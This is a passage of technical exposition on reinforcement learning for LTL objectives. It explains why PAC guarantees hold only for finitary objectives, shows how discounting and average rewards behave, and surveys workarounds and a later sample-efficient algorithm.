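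This dependence on unknown facts is unavoidable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL objective has a PAC guarantee for all finite environments if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run succeeds. "The light is on for the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the danger zone" are not.

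The proof uses pairs of environments that a learner cannot reliably tell apart. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second environment swaps the two actions. An agent that always chooses the correct action reaches the goal with probability 1, while an agent that always chooses the wrong one never reaches it.

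Until the agent has seen a transition to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which action is right. If such a transition occurs with probability p on each try, and p is one in a billion, the agent has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing one in a million tries. For any fixed number of tries, a small enough p makes seeing one just as unlikely, even if the agent can sample any action in any state.

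With discounting, the same ignorance barely reduces the agent's expected return. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1 and γ = 0.99, the right action has a value of only about one ten-millionth, so either choice is nearly optimal. Discounting makes the objective insensitive to rare, late events, which prevents a reward machine from expressing "eventually" but also makes a guarantee possible.

Long-run average rewards can express "eventually leave the room", but no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for them in all environments either. Alur and colleagues (2021) show this in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee is impossible because average rewards can encode objectives such as "never enter the danger zone".

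Yang and colleagues list several ways around their result. A designer can use finitary objectives, replace the logic with a discounted version, or accept a confidence interval that may be uninformative. The designer can also assume more about the environment. Suppose the agent in the example with the goal and the trap knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. After 6,905 tries, the chance that it has seen neither the goal nor the trap is less than 0.1%. The bound in the guarantee for regular decision processes similarly depended on the smallest nonzero probability of an observation.

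Later work has also tried to make these objectives easier to learn in practice. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) criticizes earlier methods with optimality guarantees for needing too much data and giving no practical way to choose their key settings. Shao's algorithm combines Q-learning on the product MDP with counterfactual updates like those for reward machines. Shao proves that it is optimal and reports that it needs less data than existing methods. The theorem of Yang and colleagues still rules out a PAC guarantee that covers every environment, so any guarantee for a finite amount of data requires an assumption about how rare the important transitions can be.
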